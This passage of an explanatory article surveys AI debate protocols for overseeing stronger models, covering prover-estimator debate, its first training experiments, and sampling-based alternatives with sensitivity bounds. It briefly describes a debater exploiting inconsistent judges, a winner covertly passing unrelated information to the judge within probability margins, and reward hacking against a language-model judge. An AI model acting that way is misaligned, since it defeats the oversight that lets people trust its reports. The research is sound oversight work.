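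The judge can be a weak point too. Charlie Steiner gave the example of people who rate any negative-sounding claim as improbable. An estimator that correctly predicts their verdicts ends up with inconsistent probabilities, which the prover can exploit. Irving called this a big issue. A debate is a quick way to find the result of a very long series of human judgements, so it inherits their systematic errors.

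Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied an earlier protocol in which a debater reports probabilities that need to be accurate only to within a margin. Even when the verdict is correct, the winner can adjust its reports within that margin to pass the judge information about an unrelated matter. The total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

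### First experiments

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, ran what they describe as the first full experiment with prover-estimator debate. Language models with one, three and eight billion parameters debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger commercial models replaced the human judge. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch.

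Neither learned much. For the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover changed little from its starting point. In a sample debate between the three-billion-parameter models, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all near 50%.

Guan and Hou consider the failure structural and blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way language models learn. But a simpler explanation is at least as likely, given the limitations they list. The models were small, the debates were shallow and the judge's labels were noisy. Training the eight-billion-parameter model for 120 rounds took four days. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments, and they say that the results don't refute the framework. The results do show that an equilibrium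 in a proof may be hard to reach by training.

A looser form of debate has done better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind's alignment team, compares two ways of training models on mathematics problems with a language model as the judge. When a single model was trained directly on the judge's reward, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked early and then fell, as has happened with other reward models under heavy optimization. Training two models to argue against each other could reduce this problem.

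### Sampling instead of estimating

For stable arguments, OI may be unnecessary. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, 2026) replaces the estimator with an opponent who picks subclaims at random. Suppose the prover says that 66 of the 99 studies support its claim, but fewer than 50 do. At least 17 of the 66 subclaims must then be false, so a random pick from them is false at least a quarter of the time. The next round treats the chosen subclaim the same way. After five rounds, the debate has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending at a false statement, so about 4,700 repetitions give a 99% chance of catching the lie. Checking every step would take 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, judgements.

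If the prover says instead that exactly 50 studies support the claim, a single false subclaim could overturn the argument, and random picks would rarely find it. The opponent may then object that the argument is too sensitive, and the prover loses at once. The sensitivity of any kind of argument is measured by its fractional block sensitivity ρ, which is found by solving an optimisation problem. The solution also gives how often the opponent should pick each subclaim. ρ is about 4 for the claim of 66 studies and 50 for the claim of 50. A false claim then survives d rounds with a probability of at most 1 − ρ^(−d).

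This protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, with stronger guarantees. It works on every question, not just on average. Honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, so the prover doesn't have to commit first. Soundness also holds against a prover with any amount of computing power, because the opponent never needs to know which subclaims are false. An evaluator facing a stronger system therefore doesn't need a copy of that system. The evaluator still needs a judge who gives the right verdicts and an agreed rule for how subclaims support a claim.

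*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) drops the opponent and has a single prover convince the verifier through an interactive proof. According to Li and colleagues, this method requires either a computation that still gives the right result when a small share of the human answers are wrong, or human answers with a particular algebraic structure. The computation must also be fixed in advance, whereas debaters can work out subclaims as they go.

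Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, that is, if it can only ask the judge questions and read the answers. If every step of a d-round argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every final question is different, a checker needs on the order of ρ^d judgements, even if it sees the whole argument and the assistant is honest. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, it needs at least about 820 judgements to be right 90% of the time. If each step instead has 99 subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 99, and the checker has to examine most of the 9.5 billion final questions.

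This supports Barnes's reading of the 2025 result. Debates of this kind cannot handle long arguments in which every step matters, whether the opponent estimates probabilities or samples at random. Li and colleagues see two possible ways around the limit. A protocol might exploit the prover's computational limits, since the opponent can solve the same problems. Or it might use some knowledge of how human judgement works, though they consider it implausible that anyone could have full access to its workings, as classical interactive proofs have to those of a computer program.
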